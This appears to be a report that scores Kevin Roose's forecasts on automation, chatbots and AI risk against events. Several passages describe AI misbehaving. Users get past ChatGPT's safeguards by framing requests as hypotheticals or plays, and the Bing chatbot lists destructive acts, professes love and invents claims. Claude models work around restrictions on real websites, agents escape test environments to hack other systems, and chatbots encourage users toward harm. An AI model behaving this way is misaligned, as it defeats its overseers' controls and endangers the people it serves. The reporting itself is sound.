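# Kevin Roose's predictions about automation, chatbots and AGI, scored against events

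## Automation and jobs: the forecasts of 2019 to 2021

Kevin Roose is an American journalist who covers technology and, increasingly, artificial intelligence. He joined The New York Times in 2011 to write about Wall Street, left for New York magazine, and returned as a technology columnist in 2017. In October 2022 he and Casey Newton, who writes the newsletter Platformer, started the Times podcast Hard Fork. He announced his departure from the paper in June 2026, in *Leaving The Times*, with a last Hard Fork episode planned for August. According to his website, he is now a contributing writer at The Atlantic, and he and Newton co-host Machine Gods, a podcast they make with NPR. Two of his four books, *Futureproof* (2021) and *The AGI Chronicles* (2026), are about AI.

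This report scores only Roose's own statements about the future that events could contradict. It excludes the advice ("Demote your devices") and other people's predictions that are common in his early work, such as the technology executive Kai-Fu Lee's estimate that AI would eliminate 40 percent of the world's jobs within 15 years.

The scores cover events up to December 2026. A forecast is correct if what it predicted happened, and partly correct if only a separable part did. It is wrong if events contradicted it or its deadline passed unmet, and still open if the outcome is not yet settled. A forecast is too vague to score if it has no date or measure, or if its strongest wording is "might".

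### Davos, January 2019

Roose published *The Hidden Automation Agenda of the Davos Elite* on 25 January 2019, after a week among executives at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting. He wrote that many bosses wanted machines to replace their workers as soon as possible, but "they'll never admit it in public." On panels the executives expressed concern about displaced workers, while in private meetings with consulting and technology firms, he wrote, they were racing to automate. Mohit Joshi, president of the technology firm Infosys, told him that clients who once aimed to cut their workforce by 5 or 10 percent now asked why they couldn't manage with 1 percent of it.

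Nearly all of this is reporting on what executives wanted at the time. The forecast is in the word "never", and it was wrong. In *For Some Recent Graduates, the A.I. Job Apocalypse May Already Be Here* (30 May 2025), Roose cited Klarna, a Swedish payments company that had openly said it was replacing customer service agents with chatbots, and firms that told managers to try AI on a task before hiring a person for it. A survey at Davos in January 2024 found that a quarter of the chief executives planned to cut staff by at least 5 percent and give the roles to AI, according to an opinion column in The Washington Times (2024). Klarna is the better evidence, because answering a survey isn't quite the same as admitting something in public.

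### Phil in Accounting

Two years after writing about the motive for automation at Davos, Roose described a mechanism for it. On 6 March 2021 he published *The Robots Are Coming for Phil in Accounting*, an essay adapted from *Futureproof*, which came out the same month. The essay is about robotic process automation (RPA), software that does routine office work by operating other programs. It can copy a figure from the invoicing system into the database, for example, much as a clerk would.

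RPA appeals to companies because it automates work without replacing their old computer systems. An insurer can buy a bot, a script that clicks through the old screens, instead of spending years and a fortune on a new system. To build one, a consultant asks a clerk to go through the job step by step and turns the steps into instructions. Roose described Ellen Wengert, a data processor at an Australian insurer, who came in one day to find the bot-builder in her seat and had to teach him her job. Craig Le Clair, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Roose that a bot costing $10,000 a year could replace two to four people.

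Roose told Fresh Air, in *The Age Of Automation Is Now* (March 2021), that he had long accepted the usual reassurance that technology creates new jobs to replace the ones it destroys. Reading history made him less sure, because wages, he said, took something like 50 years to catch up with profits during the Industrial Revolution. He also came to think that AI differed from earlier machines because it could do the repetitive mental work that had kept people with degrees employed. And he had found research by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who calculated that automation created new tasks faster than it destroyed old ones for most of the 20th century, but that since the late 1980s it had destroyed them faster than it created new ones.

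The book's central idea, "so-so automation", also comes from Acemoglu and Restrepo. A very productive machine displaces some workers, but it also makes goods much cheaper, so people buy more and the extra demand creates work elsewhere. A supermarket's self-checkout till displaces cashiers without leading people to buy more groceries. The threat to workers can therefore be greatest when a machine is only just good enough to be worth installing, because the savings persuade a manager to install it but are too small to benefit anyone else. In a March 2021 interview with Nilay Patel of The Verge, *The robots are coming for your office*, Roose concluded that people worried about jobs should want more sophisticated AI.

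Roose thought the pandemic had sped up automation because companies had to deal with closed offices and surges in demand, and because executives who had feared a backlash over automating call centers could now do it with little protest. Brown Alumni Magazine quoted him in 2021 as saying that changes his first draft had placed five to ten years away were already happening in 2020.

The job losses Roose described were mostly undramatic. A source in *Futureproof* explains that nobody gets fired, but there is less urgency to replace people who leave. Jobs can also disappear when a leaner competitor takes the business. MYbank, a Chinese lender, approves loans by algorithm in one second with no human involved, and a bank with 10,000 loan officers has to compete with that.

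### Scoring the office forecasts

Roose's best prediction was about which workers automation would affect. He told Patel that "the more pressing and urgent issue is white-collar automation," whereas Andrew Yang, who ran for president in 2020 on a warning about automation, talked mostly about truck drivers and factory and retail workers. Roose was correct. In 2025 the research firm Oxford Economics found that unemployment among recent graduates was concentrated in technical fields such as finance and computer science, where AI had advanced fastest. A year later Laura Ullrich, the director of economic research at the job site Indeed, told Semafor, for *The Class of 2026 is cooked*, that graduates in computer science, business and data analytics were faring worst.

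Roose made a related claim the same month, in interview highlights that GBH published. He said schools and parents had been preparing people for the future "in exactly the wrong way" by pushing technical skills like computer science. If this is read as a forecast that a computing degree would not protect its holder, it was also correct, and few people giving career advice in 2021 would have agreed with it.

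He was much less reliable on pace. "Your job is not long for this world," he told Patel's listeners who did repetitive work in a back office. He gave no date, so the prediction is too vague to score, but on its ordinary meaning, that most such jobs would be gone within a few years, it looks wrong. In its projections for 2023 to 2033, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics expected employment of bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks to fall slowly, by about 5 percent over the decade, and employment of accountants and auditors to grow by about 6 percent. Those projections could prove wrong.

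Roose's view of actuaries is easier to score. When the interviewer in Willamette Week's *The Pandemic Has Us Hurtling Toward an Era of Automation* (2021) mentioned a friend in the profession, Roose replied, "I'm actually shocked that his job hasn't been automated already," and compared it to selling buggy whips. The same government projections had actuaries among the fastest-growing occupations, up about 22 percent. His implied forecast was wrong, and it made a mistake he had warned against in his book. Roose had told Fresh Air that asking which occupations will vanish is the wrong framework, because the rote parts of a job go first and the rest often survives. He was right in his general forecast, quoted from the book in strategy+business' *Battling the bots* (2021), that the fallout "probably won't be as tidy" as some occupations dying while others escape.

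In BRINK's interview *How Can We Ensure Humans Flourish in an Age of Robots?*, Roose said he was "not as worried about a mass unemployment event" as about jobs changing and getting worse. The US unemployment rate was 4.1 percent in June 2026. He also repeated a McKinsey projection that automation could displace 45 million American workers by 2030. Displacement includes people who move to another job, so it would not necessarily show up as unemployment.

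### Simple bots or language models?

In *Futureproof*, Roose wrote that "we underestimate boring bots at our peril" and advised readers to worry less about killer drones and more about apps that process payroll 20 percent more efficiently. The phrase "at our peril" is too vague to score, but he implied a testable prediction that dull, rule-following tools would affect office work more than advanced AI would.

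The ranking was wrong. Large language models, systems trained to predict text, became the larger force, and the clearest evidence comes from the RPA industry. When Roose wrote his 2021 column, UiPath was the largest independent RPA firm, valued at $35 billion. In April 2025 Patel, introducing *UiPath CEO Daniel Dines on AI agents replacing our jobs*, said the company needed to shift quickly to AI agents, which were "radically changing the RPA business". Roose's own account changed too. Executives had dreamed of automating white-collar jobs for years, he wrote in the May 2025 column, "but until recently, the technology simply wasn't good enough." He wrote that companies had automated some routine back-office tasks, but AI had been no match for people on the harder parts of most jobs.

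That is hard to reconcile with his claim in March 2021 that office automation was "accelerating to warp speed" and transforming workplaces faster than outsiders realised. If RPA bots had been the main cause of the job losses, young office workers should have started to suffer around 2020 or 2021. The studies that find damage mostly date it from late 2022 or early 2023, after ChatGPT appeared. Technology companies also cut back their hiring at about that time, so the dates can't prove that language models caused the losses, but they make RPA an unlikely cause.

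Roose noticed language models early. He told Patel in 2021 that text from GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, was becoming much more convincing, and he correctly predicted "a lot more AI in journalism in the coming years". Also in his favour, so-so automation, in which a tool is only just good enough to install, has outlasted the bots that illustrated it and can involve large language models too. Klarna brought people back after customers complained about its chatbot. Roose had described this pattern to Patel four years earlier, when he spoke of companies that replaced workers, found the machines making mistakes, and started rehiring.

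### "Surprising, social, and scarce"

On Fresh Air, Roose named three categories of work "unlikely to be automated in the near future". Surprising work involves irregular conditions, like teaching a kindergarten class. Social work, in his broad sense, means making people feel things, and includes the work of nurses, therapists, ministers, flight attendants and baristas. Scarce work involves high stakes or rare combinations of skills. His example was the 911 operator, whom he said the public would insist on keeping human. He did not guarantee that these jobs were safe, and Australian Book Review's *Robot rules* (2021) quotes his book as saying that there is "no such thing as an inherently robot-proof job".

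The forecast has held for care work. Ullrich told Semafor in 2026 that the market for nurses and therapists was still open. But she also listed civil engineers, whose job is not to make people feel things. Demand for nurses may come more from licences, physical presence and a shortage of staff than from the human touch. The evidence does not cover baristas and flight attendants, who would test the theory better, so the forecast rates as partly correct at most.

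Roose also told Patel, more broadly, that jobs that involve making things would become "less and less valuable" while jobs that involve making people feel things would grow. The AI boom has complicated that prediction. Gary Cohn, the vice chairman of IBM, told the class of 2026 that someone who could level a cement floor could earn $260,000 at a data center. Cohn used the figure to make a point rather than as wage data, and Roose's claim about the economy's long-run direction is still open.

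Roose's forecast about creative work held up less well. strategy+business noted that he thought machines could already design clothes, though they could not yet stack shelves. But one of the book's nine rules was "Leave handprints", because he thought people pay more for work that visibly took human effort. According to Welcome to the Jungle's summary, *Futureproof* (2021), artists and artisans had a better chance than most. In 2022, OpenAI released DALL-E 2, which turns a written description into a picture. In an interview that TED (2022) published that July, Roose imagined an illustrator realising that the program was perhaps 80 percent as good and far cheaper and faster. "Creatives are not as safe as we may have thought we were," he said. In October, he wrote in *A.I.-Generated Art Is Already Transforming Creative Work* that it was too early to tell whether artists would lose their jobs.

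Some artists did lose work. *Artists are losing work, wages, and hope as bosses and clients embrace AI* lists art, graphic design and illustration among the fields that AI has hit hardest. According to the part of the article that Digital Humanities Now reprinted, companies used AI for creative work because its output was too unreliable for jobs that demand accuracy. The communication scholars Petre and Ticona add that the first work to disappear is the grunt work, such as coloring comics, that pays young artists while they improve.

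Roose wrongly expected creative work to be protected, and he said so himself within about 16 months. He could have foreseen the error from his own theory of so-so automation, which he had applied to billing departments but not to art departments. The theory also covers an illustrator's client who accepts a picture 80 percent as good at a tiny fraction of the price.

### The graduates column of 2025

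Roose returned to the subject of jobs in his May 2025 column. Unemployment among recent college graduates had reached 5.8 percent. One technology executive told him his company no longer hired software engineers below mid-level, which usually means three to seven years' experience. Another said a single data scientist now did work that had taken 75 people at his previous company. Roose conceded that such anecdotes don't add up to mass joblessness, and that most economists saw several causes for the unemployment, including a hiring slowdown at big technology firms and uncertainty over President Trump's economic policies.

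Roose's 2025 column repeats parts of *Futureproof*. The executives have the same wishes, the workers at risk have degrees, and companies again rush to install tools that aren't ready. But the technology is now dangerous because it is good. He describes AI systems that learn by trial and error to carry out tasks that take people hours or days. The endangered worker is also younger than in the book, a 22-year-old looking for a first job. In 2021 Roose had relied on researchers at Stanford and the Brookings Institution who looked for phrases that appeared in both job listings and AI patents. By that measure, midcareer professionals were among the most endangered. One of the book's villains was a founder who called his factory-planning software the "boomer remover" because it replaced older, better-paid supervisors.

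Newer evidence supports the revision. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford used payroll records from ADP to track employment by age and occupation. Among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment had fallen 13 percent since late 2022 relative to less exposed occupations, after controlling for firm-wide shocks. Employment among older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

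Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini Maasoum of Harvard tracked about 62 million workers at 285,000 US firms, and counted a firm as an adopter of generative AI if it had advertised for people to integrate the technology. From early 2023, junior employment at the adopters fell relative to other firms, while senior employment kept rising. In a conclusion quoted by Gap Letter, they called this "seniority-biased technological change". Most of the drop came from slower hiring rather than layoffs, which closely matches what the source in *Futureproof* said about not replacing people who leave. In an article on Ohio State University's site (2026), Maasoum said that graduates of mid-tier universities suffered most, because they cost a fair amount to hire but lack the skills of graduates from the most prestigious ones.

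The main weakness of the Harvard study is that firms chose whether to adopt AI. Firms that advertise for AI specialists may differ from other firms in other ways. For instance, they may have hired too many juniors in 2021. The Stanford study addresses part of this problem by making comparisons within firms, and both studies find effects in the same direction.

Roose made one forecast of his own in the column, writing that he was convinced the economic data showed "only the tip of the iceberg". Data from the first year has not supported it. OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026) gives the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's unemployment rate for recent graduates in June 2026 as 5.7 percent, which is almost exactly what it was when he wrote. That is still well above the 4.1 percent for all workers, and the unemployment rate doesn't show how many graduates settled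 for worse jobs. Roose gave no date, so the forecast is still open.

### What the averages leave out

The standing objection to these forecasts is that total employment held up. Roose acknowledged in 2021 that automation had never yet created mass unemployment, and that remains true after five years of better AI. In October 2025 the Budget Lab at Yale, working with researchers from Brookings, looked for unusual shifts in the mix of occupations since ChatGPT's release and found no discernible disruption. Molly Kinder, who co-wrote the report, had told Roose five months earlier that she was hearing "left and right" from employers who no longer needed junior analysts. She could have been right both times if employers are doing less than they say, or if the effect is too small to show up in economy-wide data.

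Roose had already answered this in the book, writing that "we don't live in the aggregate". Simple arithmetic supports his point. If a group makes up 2 percent of the workforce and loses 13 percent of its jobs, total employment falls by about a quarter of one percent. Ordinary monthly noise could hide that drop, but it is a severe slump for the people in the group.

That shows only that the averages could be hiding AI's damage. The class of 2026 had other troubles, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) lists a pandemic that interrupted high school and an economy that had stalled hiring even in technology. In a ZipRecruiter survey, 47 percent of graduates said AI had already affected hiring in their field, but rejected applicants rarely learn why they were turned down. The payroll and résumé studies are better evidence because they compare exposed workers with less exposed ones in the same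 economy. Based on these studies, Roose was right that office automation would hurt particular groups while the totals looked healthy, but he was wrong about which software would do it and mostly wrong about which age group it would hurt.

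## Chatbots and AI risk: what he expected from 2020 to 2024

Roose seems to have written little about GPT-3 when OpenAI released it in 2020. Apart from his remark to Patel the next spring that its text was getting more convincing, his earliest substantial piece is a book review from November 2021, which Picciano (2021) reprinted in full in *New Book*. *The Age of AI*, by Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher, had bored Roose, so he pasted the opening of his review into Sudowrite, a writing app that uses GPT-3, to generate the rest. One attempt repeated itself and another turned into a list of technology companies. Within minutes, though, he was getting paragraphs of analysis, some of which he thought were better than his own. The paragraphs were fluent, but they also recommended the book that had bored him as a "go-to guide".

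Roose made no forecast of his own in the review. He reported the book's prediction that AI would soon match people at a number of important tasks, and he agreed with the book that everyday software, such as the algorithms that rank social media feeds, was a much bigger near-term danger than killer robots.

### From DALL-E 2 to ChatGPT

Roose gave his first general warning on 24 August 2022, in *We Need to Talk About How Good A.I. Is Getting* (Roose, 2022). He had spent several days making pictures with DALL-E 2, and he told readers to take the technology's potential and risks seriously. He wrote that in a few years "the vast majority" of the photos, videos and text people saw online could come from AI. He also warned that people could struggle to tell whether they were corresponding with a human, and that propagandists could produce targeted misinformation on a huge scale.

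All of these forecasts are hedged with "could", so they are too vague to score. Propagandists did use the tools. OpenAI reported in May 2024 that it had shut down five covert influence campaigns that used its models, but that the models had brought them little extra audience.

The only odds in the column come from Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. She had raised her estimate of the chance of "transformational" AI by 2036 from 15 to 35 percent. The term means AI that could, for example, eliminate most white-collar knowledge jobs. Roose reported the figures and said he wasn't asking readers to take a side.

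Karpf replied the same day, in *Let's tap the brakes on this AI hype*, that the breakthroughs were real but the talk about them had got a little out of hand. Events supported Roose. ChatGPT appeared three months later, and more than a million people signed up in five days. Roose had also cautioned that advances often take a while to reach products people use. That held up too, since ChatGPT ran on an upgraded version of a model from 2020.

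Roose (2022) published his first column on the new chatbot, *The brilliance and weirdness of ChatGPT*, in December. He called ChatGPT the best chatbot that any company had released to the public and described how users were getting round its safety rules. They rephrased a forbidden request as a thought experiment, asked for a scene from a play, or told the bot to switch off its safety features. He predicted that future releases would "almost certainly close these loopholes" and others that nobody had found yet.

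That was partly correct. Developers blocked the crudest tricks, but the UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had found ways past the safeguards of every system it tested. About ten weeks after the column, Roose got a chatbot to answer a forbidden question by calling it hypothetical.

He said ChatGPT might be the beginning of the end for white-collar knowledge work, or it might be a "nifty tool" for students, jokers and customer service departments until something better replaced it. He ended with "We are not ready." The two possibilities cover almost anything that could have happened, so they are too vague to score.

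### Schools

New York City's public schools had blocked ChatGPT on their computers and networks by early January 2023. On 12 January Roose argued against such bans in *Don’t Ban ChatGPT in Schools. Teach With It* (The New York Times, 2023).

He gave three reasons. A ban wouldn't work, because students had phones and could disguise their web traffic, and AI-writing detectors were unreliable. The chatbot could also help with teaching. An English teacher in Oregon had her students use it to outline an essay, then put their laptops away and write the essay by hand. A history teacher in Rhode Island had it write ten quiz questions, of which six were usable. His main reason was that students would graduate into a world full of these chatbots and would need to know their strengths and weaknesses.

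He advised teachers to treat ChatGPT like a calculator for the rest of the school year, allowing it for some assignments and assuming that any unsupervised student was probably using it. Over the summer, they could replace take-home exams with in-class tests and discussions.

In May 2023 New York City's schools chancellor, David Banks, dropped the ban and wrote that fear had led the district to overlook the technology's potential. Roose was also correct that the tools would improve and that they would remain available unless regulators stepped in.

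In September 2026, Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* reported that New York and Los Angeles, the two largest US districts, had announced new bans on students' use of generative AI. New York's covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles's is a moratorium for all students. These decisions go against Roose's advice, but they don't yet contradict his forecast that bans would fail in practice. That forecast is still open, since a ban dropped after four months didn't really test it either. New York's new rule leaves out high schools, where most of the teachers he quoted by name worked and where his point about preparing students for jobs is strongest.

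### Two hours with Sydney

In early February 2023 Microsoft gave selected testers a new version of its Bing search engine, with a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. Roose was delighted. "I'm switching my desktop computer's default search engine to Bing," he wrote in a column that Newser quotes, adding that Google would have to fight to get him back. He thought that dwelling on such tools' mistakes risked missing how much they got right.

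He changed his mind about a week later. He spent two hours talking to the chatbot on the evening of 14 February, and on 16 February he wrote in *A Conversation With Bing’s Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (Roose, 2023) that it was "not ready for human contact". The Times published the transcript alongside the column.

Roose first asked who he was talking to and what the chatbot's internal code name was. When it declined to give the name, he asked whether it was Sydney, as others had already reported. He asked what it thought of its rules (it said it was happy with them), which new ability it would like (seeing images) and what caused it stress. Then he brought up Carl Jung's idea of a shadow self, the part of the mind that people hide and repress, and asked what the chatbot's was like.

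The chatbot first generated a summary of Jung from the web and doubted that it had a shadow self, since it was "just a chat mode". Roose urged it to tap into the feeling and to be "as unfiltered as possible". Its next reply opened with a disclaimer that this was an experiment and not "the real me". The chatbot then generated the lines that made the conversation famous, about being tired of its rules and wanting to be free, powerful and alive.

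Roose praised this as honest and vulnerable, and asked for more. He asked which destructive acts would satisfy the shadow self, and the chatbot began a list, which a safety filter erased. When he asked again, stressing that the question was hypothetical and broke no rules, the list stayed on the screen. It included wiping Bing's databases, spreading malware and manipulating users into doing illegal or dangerous things. When he pressed for something more extreme, the chatbot wrote about making a deadly virus and stealing nuclear codes before the filter cut in again. Roose pointed out that the chatbot, which could only produce text, couldn't do any of this.

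After about an hour, the chatbot told him, as a secret, that its name was Sydney and it was in love with him. Roose replied that he was happily married. The chatbot answered that he and his wife didn't love each other and had just had a boring Valentine's Day dinner. He tried to change the subject by asking for help buying a rake. It gave him sensible advice, with links, then went back to asking for his love.

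Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose the next day that the conversation was "part of the learning process" and that nobody could have discovered such things in a laboratory. Scott didn't know why the chatbot had professed love, but thought the conversation's unusual length might have contributed. By 18 February, when Mollman (2023) described how strangely the new Bing had behaved, Microsoft had limited users to five exchanges per conversation, quickly conceding that Roose had a point about the product as it then was.

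His earlier enthusiasm for Bing held up less well. If his switch from Google implied a prediction that many others would follow, that prediction was wrong. StatCounter, which measures web traffic, put Bing's worldwide share of searches at about 3 percent in early 2023 and only about 4 percent in 2025. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in 2023 that he wanted people to know Microsoft had made Google dance. Siegler later saw some hubris in that and described Bing as an also-ran. Roose was right that AI search had a future, since Google put AI-written answers at the top of its own results.

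### Did he write the part himself?

The obvious objection is that Roose had prompted the behavior that shocked him. A language model continues the conversation it is given, so a confession is a likely reply after an hour of questions about repressed desires.

Roose largely accepted this. He wrote that he had deliberately pushed the chatbot out of its comfort zone, that most people would never use it this way, and that his questions might have created the context for unhinged answers. He also suggested that the chatbot might have drawn on science fiction in which an AI seduces a human. He didn't think it was sentient, and his column attributed the conversation to "earthly, computational forces". When The Ringer (2023) had him on a podcast a few days later, however, the introduction compared the new systems to "the discovery of an alien intelligence".

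The transcript supports the objection more strongly than his caveats do. Roose himself had typed in the secret name near the start. He wrote that the declaration of love came "out of nowhere", but shortly before it he had apologised to the chatbot, asked if they could be friends, and told it that he trusted and liked it. The chatbot also accepted almost any premise he supplied. It invented three people who it said had worked on it, Alice, Bob and Carol, and when he pointed out that they weren't on the companies' websites, it said these were aliases. When he said it was unfair of them to hide their names, the chatbot agreed, and within a few lines it was claiming that all three were using it, lying to it and hurting it.

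But other people got strange behaviour without looking for it. Willison relays the case of a Reddit user who asked where the new *Avatar* film was showing. The chatbot insisted that the film wasn't out yet and was due in December 2022, while confirming that the date was February 2023. According to WHYY's *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’*, the chatbot compared a technology reporter named O'Brien to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin.

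The role-play objection refutes any claim that Sydney had desires, but Roose didn't make that claim. It weakens what he predicted much less, because a chatbot that will play whatever part a conversation suggests can still influence the person it is talking to.

### The two fears

Roose wrote that he no longer considered factual errors the biggest problem with these systems. He worried instead that the technology would learn to sway the people who used it, sometimes talking them into destructive behavior, and that it would "perhaps eventually" be able to do dangerous things on its own.

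The first fear was correct, and it had already come true in at least one case. In December 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. A London court heard in 2023 that he had discussed the plan with a chatbot companion, which encouraged him.

Roose reported a later case in *Can A.I. Be Blamed for a Teen's Suicide?* (October 2024). Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, had been intensely attached for months to a Character.AI chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. He killed himself in February 2024, and his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and several others. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI over his suicide, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his plans and discouraged him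 from confiding in his family.

Lawsuits contain allegations, and a settlement does not establish what caused the harm. Some of these users were already in distress, and nobody can know what they would have done without a chatbot. Still, the messages show the kind of influence Roose described, and knowing that the character was fictional did not protect Setzer from it.

In May 2024, after OpenAI demonstrated a flirtatious voice for ChatGPT, Roose predicted that cool, businesslike AI assistants would give way to chatbots like Samantha, the AI companion in the film *Her*. Defector's *If Kevin Roose Was ChatGPT With A Spray-On Beard, Could Anyone Tell* quotes the passage as proof of his credulity, but his forecast was correct for consumer chatbots. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, the model behind that demonstration, in August 2025, so many users protested at losing its personality that the company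 restored it for paying customers within days. The success of such products also makes his fear of their influence more serious, because people are more easily swayed by something they are attached to.

His second fear was what AI might do without a human go-between. In February 2023 this was speculation, because Bing's chatbot could do little except search the web and write. By 2026 companies were running AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on computers on their own, and some agents acted without permission. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, mostly by working around a restriction when they should have stopped. The company called the impact minimal. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had each disclosed cases in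 which agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

The second half of Roose's fear is too vague to score because he wrote "perhaps eventually". Without the "perhaps", it would count as correct, at least about the capability. But the incidents had little in common with Sydney's fantasies. In Anthropic's account, the models were mostly pursuing a task and treating a restriction as an obstacle, and they didn't talk about wanting to be free.

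### Doomerism

After his Bing column, Roose began covering people who had far worse fears about AI. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a 22-word statement that began, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority," and ranked the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI. Roose covered the statement for the Times, but the warning was not his own. Dan Hendrycks, the center's executive director, told the paper that a long list of remedies would have diluted the message. According to Columbia Journalism Review, the signatories didn't necessarily agree on what the threat would look like.

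He gave more of his own opinion that July. Anthropic, a safety-focused AI company founded in 2021 by former OpenAI employees, invited him to spend several weeks at its headquarters while it prepared to release its chatbot Claude 2. In *Inside the White-Hot Center of A.I. Doomerism*, Roose (2023) compared himself to a restaurant critic whose hosts, the kitchen staff, would only discuss food poisoning. One employee said he often couldn't sleep because he was worried about AI. Another employee predicted a 20 percent chance that a rogue AI would destroy humanity within the next decade.

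Roose asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, why anyone should build AI if it is so dangerous. Percy Liang, a computer scientist at Stanford, had told Roose that the only responsible course for a developer who truly believed in existential risk was to stop building more advanced models. Amodei answered that researchers can't study the dangers of the most capable systems without having such systems, and that if everyone with a conscience refused to build AI, only people without one would build it. He also said that the advances that make models more dangerous often help to make them safer. For example, a model that understands language better is better at detecting when a request breaks its rules.

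Roose found the last argument the weakest. It reminded him of the claim that only a good guy can stop a bad guy, and it assumed that Anthropic's motives would stay pure as competition grew, even if safety began to cost it business. Still, he left in a better mood than when he arrived. He called Anthropic's anxiety "reassuring" and thought that if social media founders had been this anxious, the world might have avoided some of the problems of the previous decade. The reader who posted extracts on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *Linkpost*, also took the piece as positive about the company.

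In December 2023 he wrote a column, *Silicon Valley Confronts a Grim New A.I. Metric*, about p(doom), insiders' shorthand for a person's estimate of the probability that AI leads to catastrophe. He thought fear of such a catastrophe was useful, but he is not known to have said in these years how likely he considered it.

Anthropic's later record supports part of his judgement. It had already kept an early version of Claude from the public in 2022 because its staff feared misuse. In 2026, after its models took unintended actions on outside websites, it suspended live internet access for all internal evaluations. The fear also seems to have been sincere rather than marketing. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger,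 who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10 percent. Two more of Anthropic's safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also supported Coxon's account, according to Fortune (2026).

It is unclear whether this fear should reassure anyone. It had led Anthropic to hold back an early model, but in late 2026 the company was still building more powerful ones, which Liang had said a true believer shouldn't do. Roose's doubt about the company's reasoning has held up better than the comfort he took from its fear. He had also written that AI was "going to get scarier", which can't be scored because it has no measure. Within about two days of Coxon's resignation, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, was calling the risk "scary as hell".

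## The yearly predictions on Hard Fork, for 2023 to 2026

Roose seldom put a date on a forecast in his columns, but he had to on Hard Fork. Once a year, in December or early January, he and Newton predicted what would happen in technology over the coming year and reviewed their previous predictions. In the rounds whose format is known, each made one prediction with high confidence, one with medium and one with low. They posted the predictions on Manifold, where people bet play money on future events. In the December 2025 episode they also set "resolution criteria", the facts that would settle whether a prediction had come true.

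The hosts graded their predictions informally. Each said how his own had turned out, and the other agreed or objected. Their confidence labels did not correspond to fixed percentages.

Ten of Roose's predictions are known. His list for 2023 is incomplete because Hard Fork's *SBF Arrested + 2023 Predictions + Your Questions Answered* (2022) advertises predictions about "mini-Musk" chief executives, the end of homework and a crackdown on TikTok without identifying who made each one. btw.media's *6 tech predictions for 2024* (2023) attributes the prediction of a TikTok ban to Roose. The homework prediction may have been Newton's, since Platformer's *13 predictions for platforms in 2023* included a prediction that ChatGPT's use in education would start a national conversation about AI.

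For 2024, btw.media lists all three of Roose's predictions but not his confidence in them. The confidence levels in the table are inferred from the order of the list, because Newton's second and third predictions that year were his medium- and low-confidence ones. The hosts reviewed their 2024 predictions in the episode *Our 2025 Tech Predictions and Resolutions + We Answer Your Questions*, but its description doesn't include their grades, so they are missing here.

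| Year | Roose's prediction | Confidence | Hosts' grade | Score from events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | The US bans TikTok | Unknown | Wrong | Wrong |
| 2024 | A chatbot without the usual restrictions gets 10 million daily users | Probably high | Unknown | Wrong |
| 2024 | White-collar workers unionize against AI job losses | Probably medium | Unknown | Too vague to score |
| 2024 | Elon Musk suppresses a story that hurts the Republican side | Probably low | Unknown | Correct |
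| 2025 | A new meme coin reaches $100 billion, then crashes | High | Wrong | Wrong |
| 2025 | Apple buys Snap | Medium | Wrong | Wrong |
| 2025 | OpenAI declares that it has achieved AGI | Low | Wrong | Wrong |
| 2026 | An AI company solves a Millennium Prize problem | High | Review not yet due | Correct |
| 2026 | A mainly AI-generated work gets a major award nomination | Medium | Review not yet due | Still open |
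| 2026 | Apple replaces Tim Cook with an outsider | Low | Review not yet due | Wrong |

### The predictions for 2023 and 2024

Roose's TikTok prediction for 2023 was wrong because it was too early. In April 2024, Congress passed a law that required the app's Chinese owner to sell it or see it banned. The ban took effect in January 2025 and lasted about a day, as Newton recalled in Platformer's *11 predictions for 2026* (2025), before President Trump repeatedly extended the deadline.

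Roose based his chatbot prediction for 2024 on the argument that people were tired of how much ChatGPT and Google's Bard refused to do, and that open-source models were getting good enough that someone would remove the guardrails from one and put it online. Hobbyists did that, but no chatbot of this kind is known to have come near 10 million daily users. The closest product from a big company was Grok, which Musk's company xAI marketed as less restricted, but non-paying users of X couldn't use it until the end of the year. ChatGPT, despite its restrictions, passed 300 million weekly users in 2024, according to Platformer's *15 predictions for 2025* (2024). Roose was right that the restrictions annoyed people, but he overestimated how many would switch because of them.

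Roose said 2024 "may be the year" that workers in fields such as law, finance, media and tech started to organize over AI. This prediction is hard to score because he gave no number of workers or workplaces. One new union would be enough on a generous reading, but a wave of organizing does not appear to have happened, since the share of American workers in unions slipped from 10.0 to 9.9 percent that year.

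His prediction about Musk was far more specific, and it came true. In October 2020 Twitter restricted a New York Post article about the contents of a laptop belonging to Hunter Biden, the son of the Democratic candidate, and Musk later cited such decisions as evidence of the platform's bias. Roose predicted that damaging material about the Republican side would appear before the 2024 election and that Musk would throttle access to it. In September 2024 the journalist Ken Klippenstein published the Trump campaign's hacked research file on its vice-presidential candidate, JD Vance. X suspended Klippenstein's account and blocked links to the file. The company said he had broken its rule against posting private information, and the file did include Vance's addresses and most of his Social Security number. The prediction still counts as correct because it named the platform, the owner, the motive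 and roughly the month.

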